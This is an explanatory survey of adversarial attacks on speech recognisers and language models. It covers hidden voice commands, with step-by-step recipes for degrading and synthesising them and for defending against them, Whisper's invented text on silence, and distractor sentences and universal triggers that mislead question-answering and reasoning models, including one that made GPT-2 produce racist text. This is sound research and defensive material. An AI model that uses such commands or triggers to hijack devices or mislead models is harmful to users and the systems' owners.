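A noise that a phone transcribes as a command can make the phone open a web page or post its owner's location, whereas a fooling image produces only a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues called such sounds hidden voice commands. An attacker could put one in a popular online video or play it over the loudspeakers in an office lift.

### What a recogniser keeps of a sound

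Recognisers of the time worked in four stages. Pre-processing removed very quiet stretches and any pitches outside the range of the human voice. Feature extraction, as in DeepSpeech, reduced each short frame of the remaining sound to a few numbers. A trained model matched these numbers to possible texts, and post-processing ranked the texts using grammar and neighbouring words.

The attacks exploit feature extraction. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, computes the usual summary, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), as

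MFCC(x) = C · log(B · |Ax|²)

Here x is a frame of 410 numbers, or 26 milliseconds of sound. A computes the strength and timing of 257 frequencies in the frame, and the squaring discards the timing. B adds the results up into 40 bands, and C condenses the logarithms of those 40 sums into 13 features. Frames overlap, so each one adds only 160 new sound values, but that is still far more than its 13 features. Many different sounds must therefore have almost the same features. Some of them do not sound like speech, and the attacker has to find one of those.

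### Degrading a spoken command

The black-box attack, which Vaidya and colleagues devised in 2015, removes detail from an ordinary spoken command.

1. Record the command, for instance with a text-to-speech program.
2. Compute its MFCCs and convert them back into sound, which loses detail and adds noise.
3. Play the result to the recogniser. If the transcription is wrong, go back to step 2 and keep more detail.
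4. If the transcription is right, listen to the sound. If it is still intelligible, go back to step 2 and keep less detail.

The recogniser would have discarded most of the lost detail anyway, but people use it to understand speech.

Carlini and colleagues repeated this attack on a newer version of Google's recogniser. In a conference room with recorded background noise, they played three commands to an iPhone and a Samsung phone about three metres away. They also paid online workers to transcribe the commands. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning, without knowing which version the worker had heard. The table gives the percentage of correct results. Each entry for the phones is based on 40 trials.

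| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, hidden | Listeners, normal | Listeners, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

The attack worked well for "OK Google". It failed for "Call 911", which the phones recognised less often than before and the listeners slightly more often. The likely cause is priming. Someone who already knows what a distorted recording says tends to hear the words in it, and the attacker who listens in step 4 always knows. The researchers had believed their version of "Call 911" was unintelligible. They suggest testing candidates on several rounds of new listeners, which an attacker could also do. "Call 911" may also have been easy to guess because Americans know the phrase so well.

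No worker in the study heard both versions of the same command, a precaution against priming. But workers were told that the recordings were of human speech, could replay them, and earned 20 cents extra for each correct transcription. A bystander who hears a burst of noise once, without expecting words, would probably understand less.

### Building a command from phonemes

The white-box attack targeted Sphinx, whose inner workings are public. Sphinx treats a word as a sequence of phonemes, such as the "t" and "oo" in "two", and splits each phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end. For each part, it stores a statistical description of the typical features and how they change from frame to frame. It then searches for the sequence of parts, and so of words, that best fits the recording.

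Carlini and colleagues first used their knowledge of the exact feature calculation to imitate the MFCCs of a spoken command. The results were no harder to understand than those of the black-box attack. They then started from the written phrase instead of a recording. For each part of each phoneme, the improved attack picks features that score highly in Sphinx's stored description. It then uses gradient descent to find 160 new sound values that produce those features, and moves on to the next frame.

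The attack also keeps phonemes short, aiming for four frames each, where normal speech may use a dozen. The minimum is three. Repeating part of a phoneme makes little difference to Sphinx's score, but people find speech much harder to follow when the phonemes are so short. The command "okay google, take a picture" took 101 frames, or about one second.

At first these sounds worked only as files, because they contained spikes that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce. The researchers penalised the spikes and had their program play and record each candidate during the search. The program then corrected its target by the difference between the intended features and the recorded ones. Making one command this way took about 32 hours.

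Sphinx recognised the finished command 82 of the 100 times it was played, in a quiet room with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker. Only 1 of 377 transcriptions by online workers had the right meaning, and 10% contained at least half of the phonemes. For a phrase spoken normally, 74% of transcriptions had the right meaning.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether people heard the sound as speech. They placed a hidden command between two spoken phrases, and only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe it. This test is better evidence about bystanders because the workers decided for themselves what counted as speech.

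### Warnings, challenges and a detector

The simplest defence is for a phone to beep, vibrate or flash whenever it accepts a command. An attacker would struggle to cancel the beep with an opposite sound wave, because removing 90% of a 1 kHz tone would require placing the source to within three inches, and the cancellation would have to work at both of the owner's ears. This defence's greater weakness is that people learn to ignore warnings.

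A phone could also ask for confirmation with an audio CAPTCHA, a distorted recording that people are supposed to transcribe more easily than computers. This would have offered little protection even in 2016, when Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the challenges from Google's reCaptcha.

Another defence is to degrade all incoming sound slightly, since hidden commands are already close to unrecognisable. When Carlini and colleagues deleted a random 8% of the sound values, the share of black-box commands that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by only about one percentage point. Deleting 20% cut the share of commands transcribed correctly to 7.5%, but accuracy on normal speech fell by 14 points.

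The most accurate defence was a simple classifier that used statistics of the sound to tell normal commands from hidden ones. It caught 99.8% of the hidden commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones. Even that small error rate could be a nuisance, because if one command in 10,000 were an attack, the classifier would reject about 20 normal commands for each attack it caught.

The 99.8% applies to commands made by the same black-box method as the ones in the training data. On 51 white-box commands, which the detector had not seen in training, the rate fell to 69.3%, although nobody had designed them to evade it. A test on known attacks therefore shows that one way of making hidden commands leaves recognisable traces, but not how the detector would do against another method or an attacker who can test sounds on it first. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might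 succeed.

### One method for many recognisers

The black-box attack needs careful adjustment by ear, and the white-box attack needs complete knowledge of one recogniser. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, looked for changes that would work on many recognisers because most of them process sound in similar ways. They used four:

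- reversing the sound within very short windows, some only a millisecond long
- randomising the timing of each frequency while keeping its strength
- adding loud tones above the range of speech, which pre-processing removes
- speeding up the command as far as the recogniser allows

Reversal was the most effective. A snippet of sound contains the same frequencies at the same strengths whether it plays forwards or backwards. Only their timing changes, and the squaring step discards that. The match is not exact, because the attacker's windows don't line up with the recogniser's frames, but the attack still worked. People hear the abrupt jumps between windows as noise.

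The researchers tested ten systems that transcribe speech and two that identify speakers. Seven of the 12 were commercial. For every test phrase, they found a distorted version that the system still handled correctly, usually within ten queries for the commercial systems. The speaker systems still matched the distorted recordings to the original voice, so a voice check would not stop an attacker who had a suitable recording of the owner. When the researchers played distorted commands through a loudspeaker one foot from the microphone, six of the transcription systems recognised 20 of 24 commands, and a seventh recognised all 15 they tried. One of the six failed on the most distorted versions, so they used milder ones.

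Abdullah and colleagues argued from research on hearing that people would not understand the commands, and picked the worst-sounding versions by ear. They did not test this on listeners, and considered online listening tests unreliable because workers differ in age, hearing, first language and equipment. Those differences make the exact percentages uncertain, but they affect normal and hidden commands alike, so they cannot easily explain a drop from 89% to 22%. Choosing by ear is riskier because it can lead to the same mistake as with "Call 911".

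### Commands in noise and commands in music

Later listening tests suggest that this worry was justified. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, distinguish hidden voice commands, which sound like noise, from integrated commands, which are altered examples made from a real recording such as a song. KENKU, their attack, makes both kinds by solving

minimise ‖MFCC(x′) − MFCC(y)‖₂ + λ · P

where y is an ordinary recording of the command and x′ is the attack sound. The first term keeps the features close to those of the spoken command. For a noise-like command, P is −‖x′ − y‖₂, which pushes the waveform away from the recording. For an integrated command, P is the size of the change to the song. The number λ sets the balance between being recognised and being hidden.

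Wu and colleagues compared KENKU with the 2019 attack and their own reconstruction of the 2016 black-box attack. All three attacks produced noise-like versions of ten commands that worked on five commercial transcription services. About 50 people listened to each sound. The table shows the percentage who identified the command after one hearing and within two hearings.

| Attack | One hearing | Two hearings |
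|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, black-box | 59.8 | 80.4 |
| Abdullah and colleagues | 46.4 | 71.0 |
| KENKU, noise-like | 46.0 | 69.8 |
| KENKU, in music | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The 2019 attack hid commands better than the older black-box attack, as its designers had argued, but most people still understood the commands after a second hearing. The comparison left out the white-box attack on Sphinx, whose commands were far harder to understand.

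Commands in music seem much better hidden than commands in noise-like sounds, but part of the difference may be that listeners were asked different questions. People who heard the noise-like sounds knew the sounds contained obfuscated speech and had to guess the words. People who heard the songs first chose between "normal", "noisy" and "someone talking", and wrote down words only if they chose "someone talking". The music versions were also less reliable through a loudspeaker. On the phone assistants Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, they worked 60% of the time at 10 centimetres and 17% at one metre, compared with 100% and 27% for the noise-like versions.

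The noise-like commands also got past several newer detectors. One runs several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcriptions differ. KENKU still succeeded against it every time, because its commands imitate features that the recognisers share. The most effective detector, which compares transcriptions before and after distorting the sound, cut KENKU's success rate to 66%.

### What do current recognisers write when nobody speaks?

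Recent attacks on audio models, such as the echo-like changes that Chen and colleagues made in 2026, often start from a real recording. Much of the recent work on noise instead studies ordinary sounds that nobody designed to fool a recogniser. This work usually examines Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month.

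Whisper uses two networks, an encoder and a decoder, instead of a phoneme model like the one in Sphinx. The encoder summarises the sound. The decoder generates the text piece by piece from that summary and the text it has already generated. The decoder is therefore a language model, and it can continue a sentence even when the sound contains nothing to transcribe.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and the model output words for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). Zolkepli found higher rates for the same model: 61.9% for silence, 97.0% for music and 89.9% for other sounds without speech. Differences in the sounds, clip lengths and settings probably explain much of the gap. In the Barański study, the rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% for ten-second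 clips and 62% for thirty-second clips.

The text Whisper invents from ordinary noise is repetitive. "Thank you" made up a quarter of it and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and some files produced "subtitles by the amara org community". Whisper was trained on recordings from the internet, where stretches without speech may come with unrelated captions. The same sound often produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length. This error is a much weaker failure than a hidden voice command, because the sound has so little influence on the words that an attacker could not easily use it to issue a chosen command.

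Whisper has a filter for such cases, which drops a segment if the estimated probability of "no speech" is high and the average confidence in the text is low. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented sentences often pass the filter because the model's confidence in them is high and its estimated probability of "no speech" is low. The filter let through 86.9% of their non-speech clips. Shifting the encoder's internal values away from those typical of such errors cut this to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

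Whisper's internal values do seem to contain the information needed to output nothing when there is no speech. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained a simple linear classifier on the decoder's internal values for 400 speech clips and 400 non-speech clips, concentrating on noises that Whisper had transcribed as words. At many layers, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly. But the speech and the noise came from different collections, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, give the same warning about a similar result of their own.

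Borodin and colleagues also looked at the score Whisper gives to ending the transcript. This score separates noise from speech fairly well, but on noise some word usually scores higher, so Whisper writes that word. A small version of Whisper wrote words for 96.2% of their non-speech clips. Adding a constant to the ending score cut this to 24.3%, but Whisper then returned nothing for 7.4% of real speech clips. Retraining the ending score cut the rate to 0.2%, but Whisper then returned nothing for 67.7% of the speech.

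Training on noise paired with empty transcripts can have the same side effect. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that had been trained this way. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but returned nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. To fix this, Zolkepli added training recordings of a synthetic voice saying phrases such as "thank you for watching", so that the model had to use the sound to determine whether a phrase was spoken. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recognised more of these phrases when somebody said them, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

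A voice detector, a separate program that removes stretches without speech before transcription, also helps. When Barański and colleagues added noise before or after spoken sentences, Whisper's word error rate rose to 105% (it can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). With a good voice detector, it was 8%. But a voice detector may not stop deliberately designed noise. Abdullah and colleagues ran a standard one on 36 of their hidden commands, and it detected speech in all of them.

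Some newer models can report that a recording contains no speech, but others still invent words. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser with a dedicated output for recordings without speech. *MECAT* (2025) tests audio-language models, which answer questions about sound in free text. On two clips without speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either, while a small Qwen2.5-Omni model quoted a speaker as saying "I'm gonna be a daddy". Two clips are too few to rank models. On the much larger *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), even the two best of ten models, one of them Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave unsupported answers more than 30% of the time. All ten did worst on music and best on speech.

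Larger language models may even make invented words more common. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers built around language models of three sizes on people reading aloud. As the language model grew from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the overall word error rate fell from 6.6% to 4.7%, but the study's measure of invented words rose from 8.7% to 12.8%. In a basic version of the recogniser, the model relied almost entirely on text rather than sound when it produced such words.

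## How does added text lead a model away from the right answer?

Jia and Liang gave a question-answering model an encyclopaedia paragraph about the Super Bowl, the final of American professional football. The paragraph mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When they asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the model answered "John Elway". They then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence is easy to understand, unlike a hidden voice command, and a reader can see that it is about someone else.

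The paragraph came from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Jia and Liang call an added sentence compatible if it does not contradict the correct answer. If the added sentence named another quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the question would have two defensible answers, and a model that gave the new one would not be wrong. Jia and Liang put the sentence at the end because the first sentence of a paragraph usually introduces its topic, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

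### Building a sentence that seems to answer the question

Their main method, AddSent, builds a distractor, which is added content that leaves the correct answer unchanged but leads the model to a wrong one. AddSent starts from the question, for example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from a dictionary, and names and numbers with the words that have the closest embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign". Word-substitution attacks try to keep the meaning, but here the change of meaning is what makes the sentence compatible.
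2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang wrote one fake answer for each of 26 types, and the one for a proper noun was "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to repair it. Five online workers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible.

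AddSent then runs the model on each of the remaining versions (up to five) and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random without running the model, so every model gets the same sentence.

AddAny allows the added text to be ungrammatical. It starts with ten random common words and visits their positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected score. With a ten-word question, one pass takes about 300 queries, and the search makes up to six passes. If the first three passes fail, it adds four more random starting sequences and works on all five. The search needs access to the model's probabilities, because changing one word often makes the right answer less likely without changing the model's first choice. AddCommon is the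 same search without the words from the question.

The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", all of its words are correct, but it has given only half of the words in the right answer, so the F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 out of 100. The table gives average scores on 1,000 questions for the four models used to develop the attacks, for all sixteen models tested, and for people.

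| Added text | Four models | Sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

People lost 13.1 points under AddSent but only 3.4 under AddOneSent, mostly because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five results, so a careless slip on any version counts. If workers slip on 3% of questions for reasons unrelated to the added sentence, the chance of at least one slip over five versions is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. The wrong answers also support this explanation. When people went wrong after the addition, only 27.3% of their answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models. AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison, and under it the models still lost about 29 points.

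The added sentences were almost always compatible with the right answer. In 100 cases where AddSent had fooled one of the models, Jia and Liang found only one added sentence that could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

They also ran the first three steps of AddSent on every training example and retrained BiDAF, one of the four models, on the old and new examples together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary paragraphs. They then changed the attack slightly, putting the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

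### Oversensitive or overstable?

Jia and Liang argue that added sentences exploit a model's overstability, whereas altered images exploit oversensitivity. An overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same, so when asked where Tesla moved in 1880, it accepts the sentence about Tadakatsu as an answer.

The errors under AddSent fit this account well. Models were more likely to still answer correctly when the original paragraph contained an exact phrase from the question. For one model, the paragraph contained a run of four words from the question in 41.5% of the cases it got right and 21.0% of those it got wrong. Models also failed less often on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, so the added sentence has little in common with a short question but still shares most of its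 words with a long one.

AddAny's gibberish is harder to explain this way, since it has no meaning for a model to confuse with another. A looser version of the account might still work, in which the model treats any string containing the question's words as relevant. The gap between AddAny and AddCommon supports this, because allowing words from the question lowered the average score by another 39 points. But AddCommon had already lowered it by 30 points without adding the question's words to its list. The comparison is imperfect, because that list, the 1,000 most common English words, includes words that appear in many questions, such as "who" and "when".

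Transfer between models is better evidence. If all the models matched words in the same way, gibberish that fooled one should fool the rest. AddSent's sentences do transfer. When they were chosen to fool one model, that model scored 31 on average and the other three scored 36. With AddAny's gibberish, the target scored 7 and the others 51. Much of AddAny's effect therefore depends on peculiarities of the model under attack, which looks more like oversensitivity.

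*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) shows the same thing without any search. The experiment put about 10,000 tokens of random-letter words in front of exam questions. Average accuracy hardly changed for most of the eight language models tested, but individual questions became much easier or much harder. The affected questions differed between models, and the average correlation between two models on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.00. This is oversensitivity by definition, because meaningless text changed the answers. AddAny seems to exploit both oversensitivity and overstability, the latter by including words from the question.

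### One trigger for every input

AddSent and AddAny need a new addition for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, fixed pieces of text that cause errors when added to many different inputs. They wanted to

minimise, over all triggers s, the average of L(ỹ, f(s + x)) over the inputs x

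where f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants and L is the loss for that output. The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the" and adds it to a batch of inputs. At each position in the trigger, it uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to find the words that would lower the loss most. It keeps the best replacements, moves to another batch and repeats. It needs white-box access, but anyone can use the finished trigger.

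In their tests on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded opinion words such as "amazing" from their triggers, since these would prove little. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

The most extreme results came from SNLI, a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because a reader could take "nobody" as a denial. That explanation is less plausible for the trigger "championship", which left all three models' accuracy below 1%.

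Much of the effect comes from SNLI's training data. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions in that data, so a model can learn to rely on it. Wallace and colleagues also picked words from such statistics alone, without any search, and adding "tv" cut one model's accuracy to 1.45%.

On SQuAD, the attacker chose an answer in advance and searched for about eight words to put around it. The trigger for "where" questions made BiDAF answer "new york" 46.7% of the time, whatever the paragraph. Success rates were 48.3% for "who", 44.0% for "when" and 31.6% for "why". Changing only "new york" to "los angeles" in the trigger raised the rate to 49.2%, so most of the effect came from the surrounding words. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time. BiDAF evidently selected a phrase that suited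 the question word and often made little use of the rest of the question, another example of overstability.

A trigger can also influence a model that writes free text. Six tokens made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples, and the same tokens worked almost as often on a larger version. But most of these triggers are ungrammatical, and simple filters can catch them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives this as the reason to look for triggers that read naturally.

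### How many added words are enough?

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, offer an explanation based on chance. In any finite set of training texts, some words will turn up more often in one class through luck alone, and a large vocabulary contains many such words. A classifier learns these accidents along with the real patterns, and an attacker can exploit them. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for every word, they derive a limit on how many added words an attacker needs. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the number is at most

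⌈ rLη / (σ · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V))) ⌉, where σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1)

The numerator is the most evidence that the text can contain for its correct class.

- L is the number of words in the text.
- r is the largest share of them that are informative, meaning that they really are more common in one class.
- η is the most that one informative word can contribute, measured as the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the correct class.

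The denominator is the evidence that the most misleading word carries for the wrong class.

- V is the number of uninformative words in the vocabulary, which are equally common in both classes in the long run.
- p is the highest probability that any given one of them fills a place in a text.
- D is the number of words in the training data.
- σ is a cautious estimate of the typical size of a chance association.
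- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ, which also appeared in the formula for errors in noisy pictures.
- ρ is the chance that the limit fails.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

If a review has 200 words, and 5% of them are informative and twice as common in the correct class, then η is about 0.7 and the numerator is 0.05 × 200 × 0.7 = 7. If the training data contain a million words, and the vocabulary has 10,000 uninformative words, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, then σ is about 0.22. For a 5% chance of failure, Φ⁻¹(0.05^(1/10,000)) is 3.43, so the most misleading word carries evidence of at least 0.77. Dividing 7 by 0.77 gives 9.1, so ten added words are enough. They can all be the same word if the classifier counts every copy.

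The true σ is about twice the formula's value when the classes are equally large, so five words would probably be enough. More training data helps the defender because chance variation averages out. With 100 million training words, σ is ten times smaller and the limit rises from 10 to 92. Vocabulary size matters much less, and doubling it lowers the limit only from 10 to 9.

For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that each misleading word shifts the score by some minimum amount. They also suggest that their result explains attacks on reading comprehension, but evidence from SQuAD is against this. Wallace and colleagues built SQuAD triggers from the words most strongly associated with each type of question, and the best trigger worked only slightly better than the target answer alone. Even on SNLI, where such associations alone produced strong triggers, the link between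 "nobody" and contradiction more likely reflects the habits of the people who wrote the sentences than an accident of sampling.

### One sentence too many in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Jessica is therefore 24, with or without an added sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems but 72.4% of the longer versions. GPT-3.5 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. For only 6% of the problems, Codex gave the right answer whichever of the tested sentences was added.

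Sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy the most. Codex scored 63.1% with them and 80.7% with sentences on another topic. This resembles the word matching in SQuAD. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. The drop from 95% is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and almost any change to the wording could have turned them into failures.

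Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training on arithmetic problems with strong distractors improved results even on problems unlike those in the training data. BiDAF, by contrast, had learned little from retraining beyond how to handle distractors made in one way.

Irrelevant sentences can mislead even reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CatAttack. The researchers used a language model to propose additions to mathematics problems, and tried them first on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. V3 gave wrong answers to 574 of the 1,618 altered problems, and R1 gave wrong answers to 114 of those 574. When the researchers checked the successful attacks on R1 by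 hand, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning. From the valid ones they took three additions that fit any problem, and tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each model went wrong with these additions than without them.

| Added text | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
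| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question asking if the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row corresponds to a rise in R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, and in the smaller model's from 2.8% to 8.0%. Rajeev and colleagues present this as a threefold increase in errors, but the comparison has the same flaw as the human scores under AddSent, because a problem counts as failed if any of three attempts fails. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single answer, three attempts without any trigger would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time, and the same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. The rows for single triggers are better evidence, and they suggest that the savings advice and the leading question cause some errors, although with 225 problems each rate reflects only a few errors. The cat fact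 had no effect on R1, despite the paper's claim that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The triggers also made answers longer. With a trigger, R1's answers were more than twice their original length in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI o1's were in 9.9%. Some of these would have been longer anyway, since a reasoning model's answers to the same question vary in length.

### Are stronger models harder to distract?

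On short problems with plainly irrelevant additions, the best recent models lose little or no accuracy. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserts unnecessary steps into mathematical reasoning. Accuracy stayed at 99% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and rose by one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini dropped from 100% to 96%. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than most other models. The content of the rules mattered more than the extra length. In a test that separated length from content, Qwen3-32B, the most distractible model, scored 75.7% on longer puzzles and 76.7% on the originals.

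Stronger models are not always harder to distract, though. *QMFOL* also reports that Qwen3.5-27B reasoned better than DeepSeek V3.2 but was easier to distract. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Qwen3.5-9B made no errors even with 128 added rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which is larger and trained to reason, got only 65% right with 64 added rules.

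Added text does far more damage when it resembles the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven sets of questions, on subjects ranging from document search to mathematics and the use of software tools. It adds a random document, an unrelated chat or a "hard negative", which is a misleading text that a language model wrote for the question. The table gives overall scores.

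| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on clean questions, lost 38% of its score to hard negatives, a larger share than any of the three models below it in the table lost. The damage also varied by task. Its score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on one set of questions that required combining several documents. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that accidentally helped, but that check does not test for compatibility, so some of the misleading texts may have supported a second answer.

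The headline figure, an 80% drop for a small version of DeepSeek R1, depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. This model's score on one set fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop would be about 45%.

Zhang and colleagues' invented words can be used to compare newer models. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question without the added words and 20 with them. They measured harm as the average fall in accuracy on the tenth of the questions where accuracy fell most, minus the fall expected from chance alone. The results below are for multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with the models' reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

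| Model | Accuracy, nothing added (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Fall in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 47.3 |

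GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model here. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate, but its accuracy fell more than twice as far in the worst tenth. Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less steady. On a similar test, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 20 points higher than the base model, but its accuracy fell by 40.7 points in the worst tenth, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

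Reasoning helped against the invented words. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its fall in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points, and even a little reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. But with Lee and colleagues' distractors, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. The two results may be compatible, because a model can build a long argument on a misleading document but can't reason about random letters. Longer reasoning may also just be a sign that the question was hard.

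Stronger models are mostly less distracted by obviously irrelevant text, but this improvement is much less consistent when the text resembles an answer. These 2026 tests used random or ready-made additions rather than searching for the words that would most mislead each model, as AddAny does. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would perform against a determined attacker.

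Specific training seems to matter at least as much as general ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut a Russian-made base model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, although extra training on long texts had raised its scores on standard long-text tests. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10%.

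## How are images, sound and program files padded with misleading content?

An attacker can add content to a paragraph, an email, a recording or a program file by making it longer. A picture has a fixed number of pixels, so anything added to it has to cover part of the original. The additions work for different reasons. Some carry more evidence than the real content, some fill space that only the classifier processes, and some trigger a rule that determines which parts the classifier processes or when it stops.

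### Good words in spam

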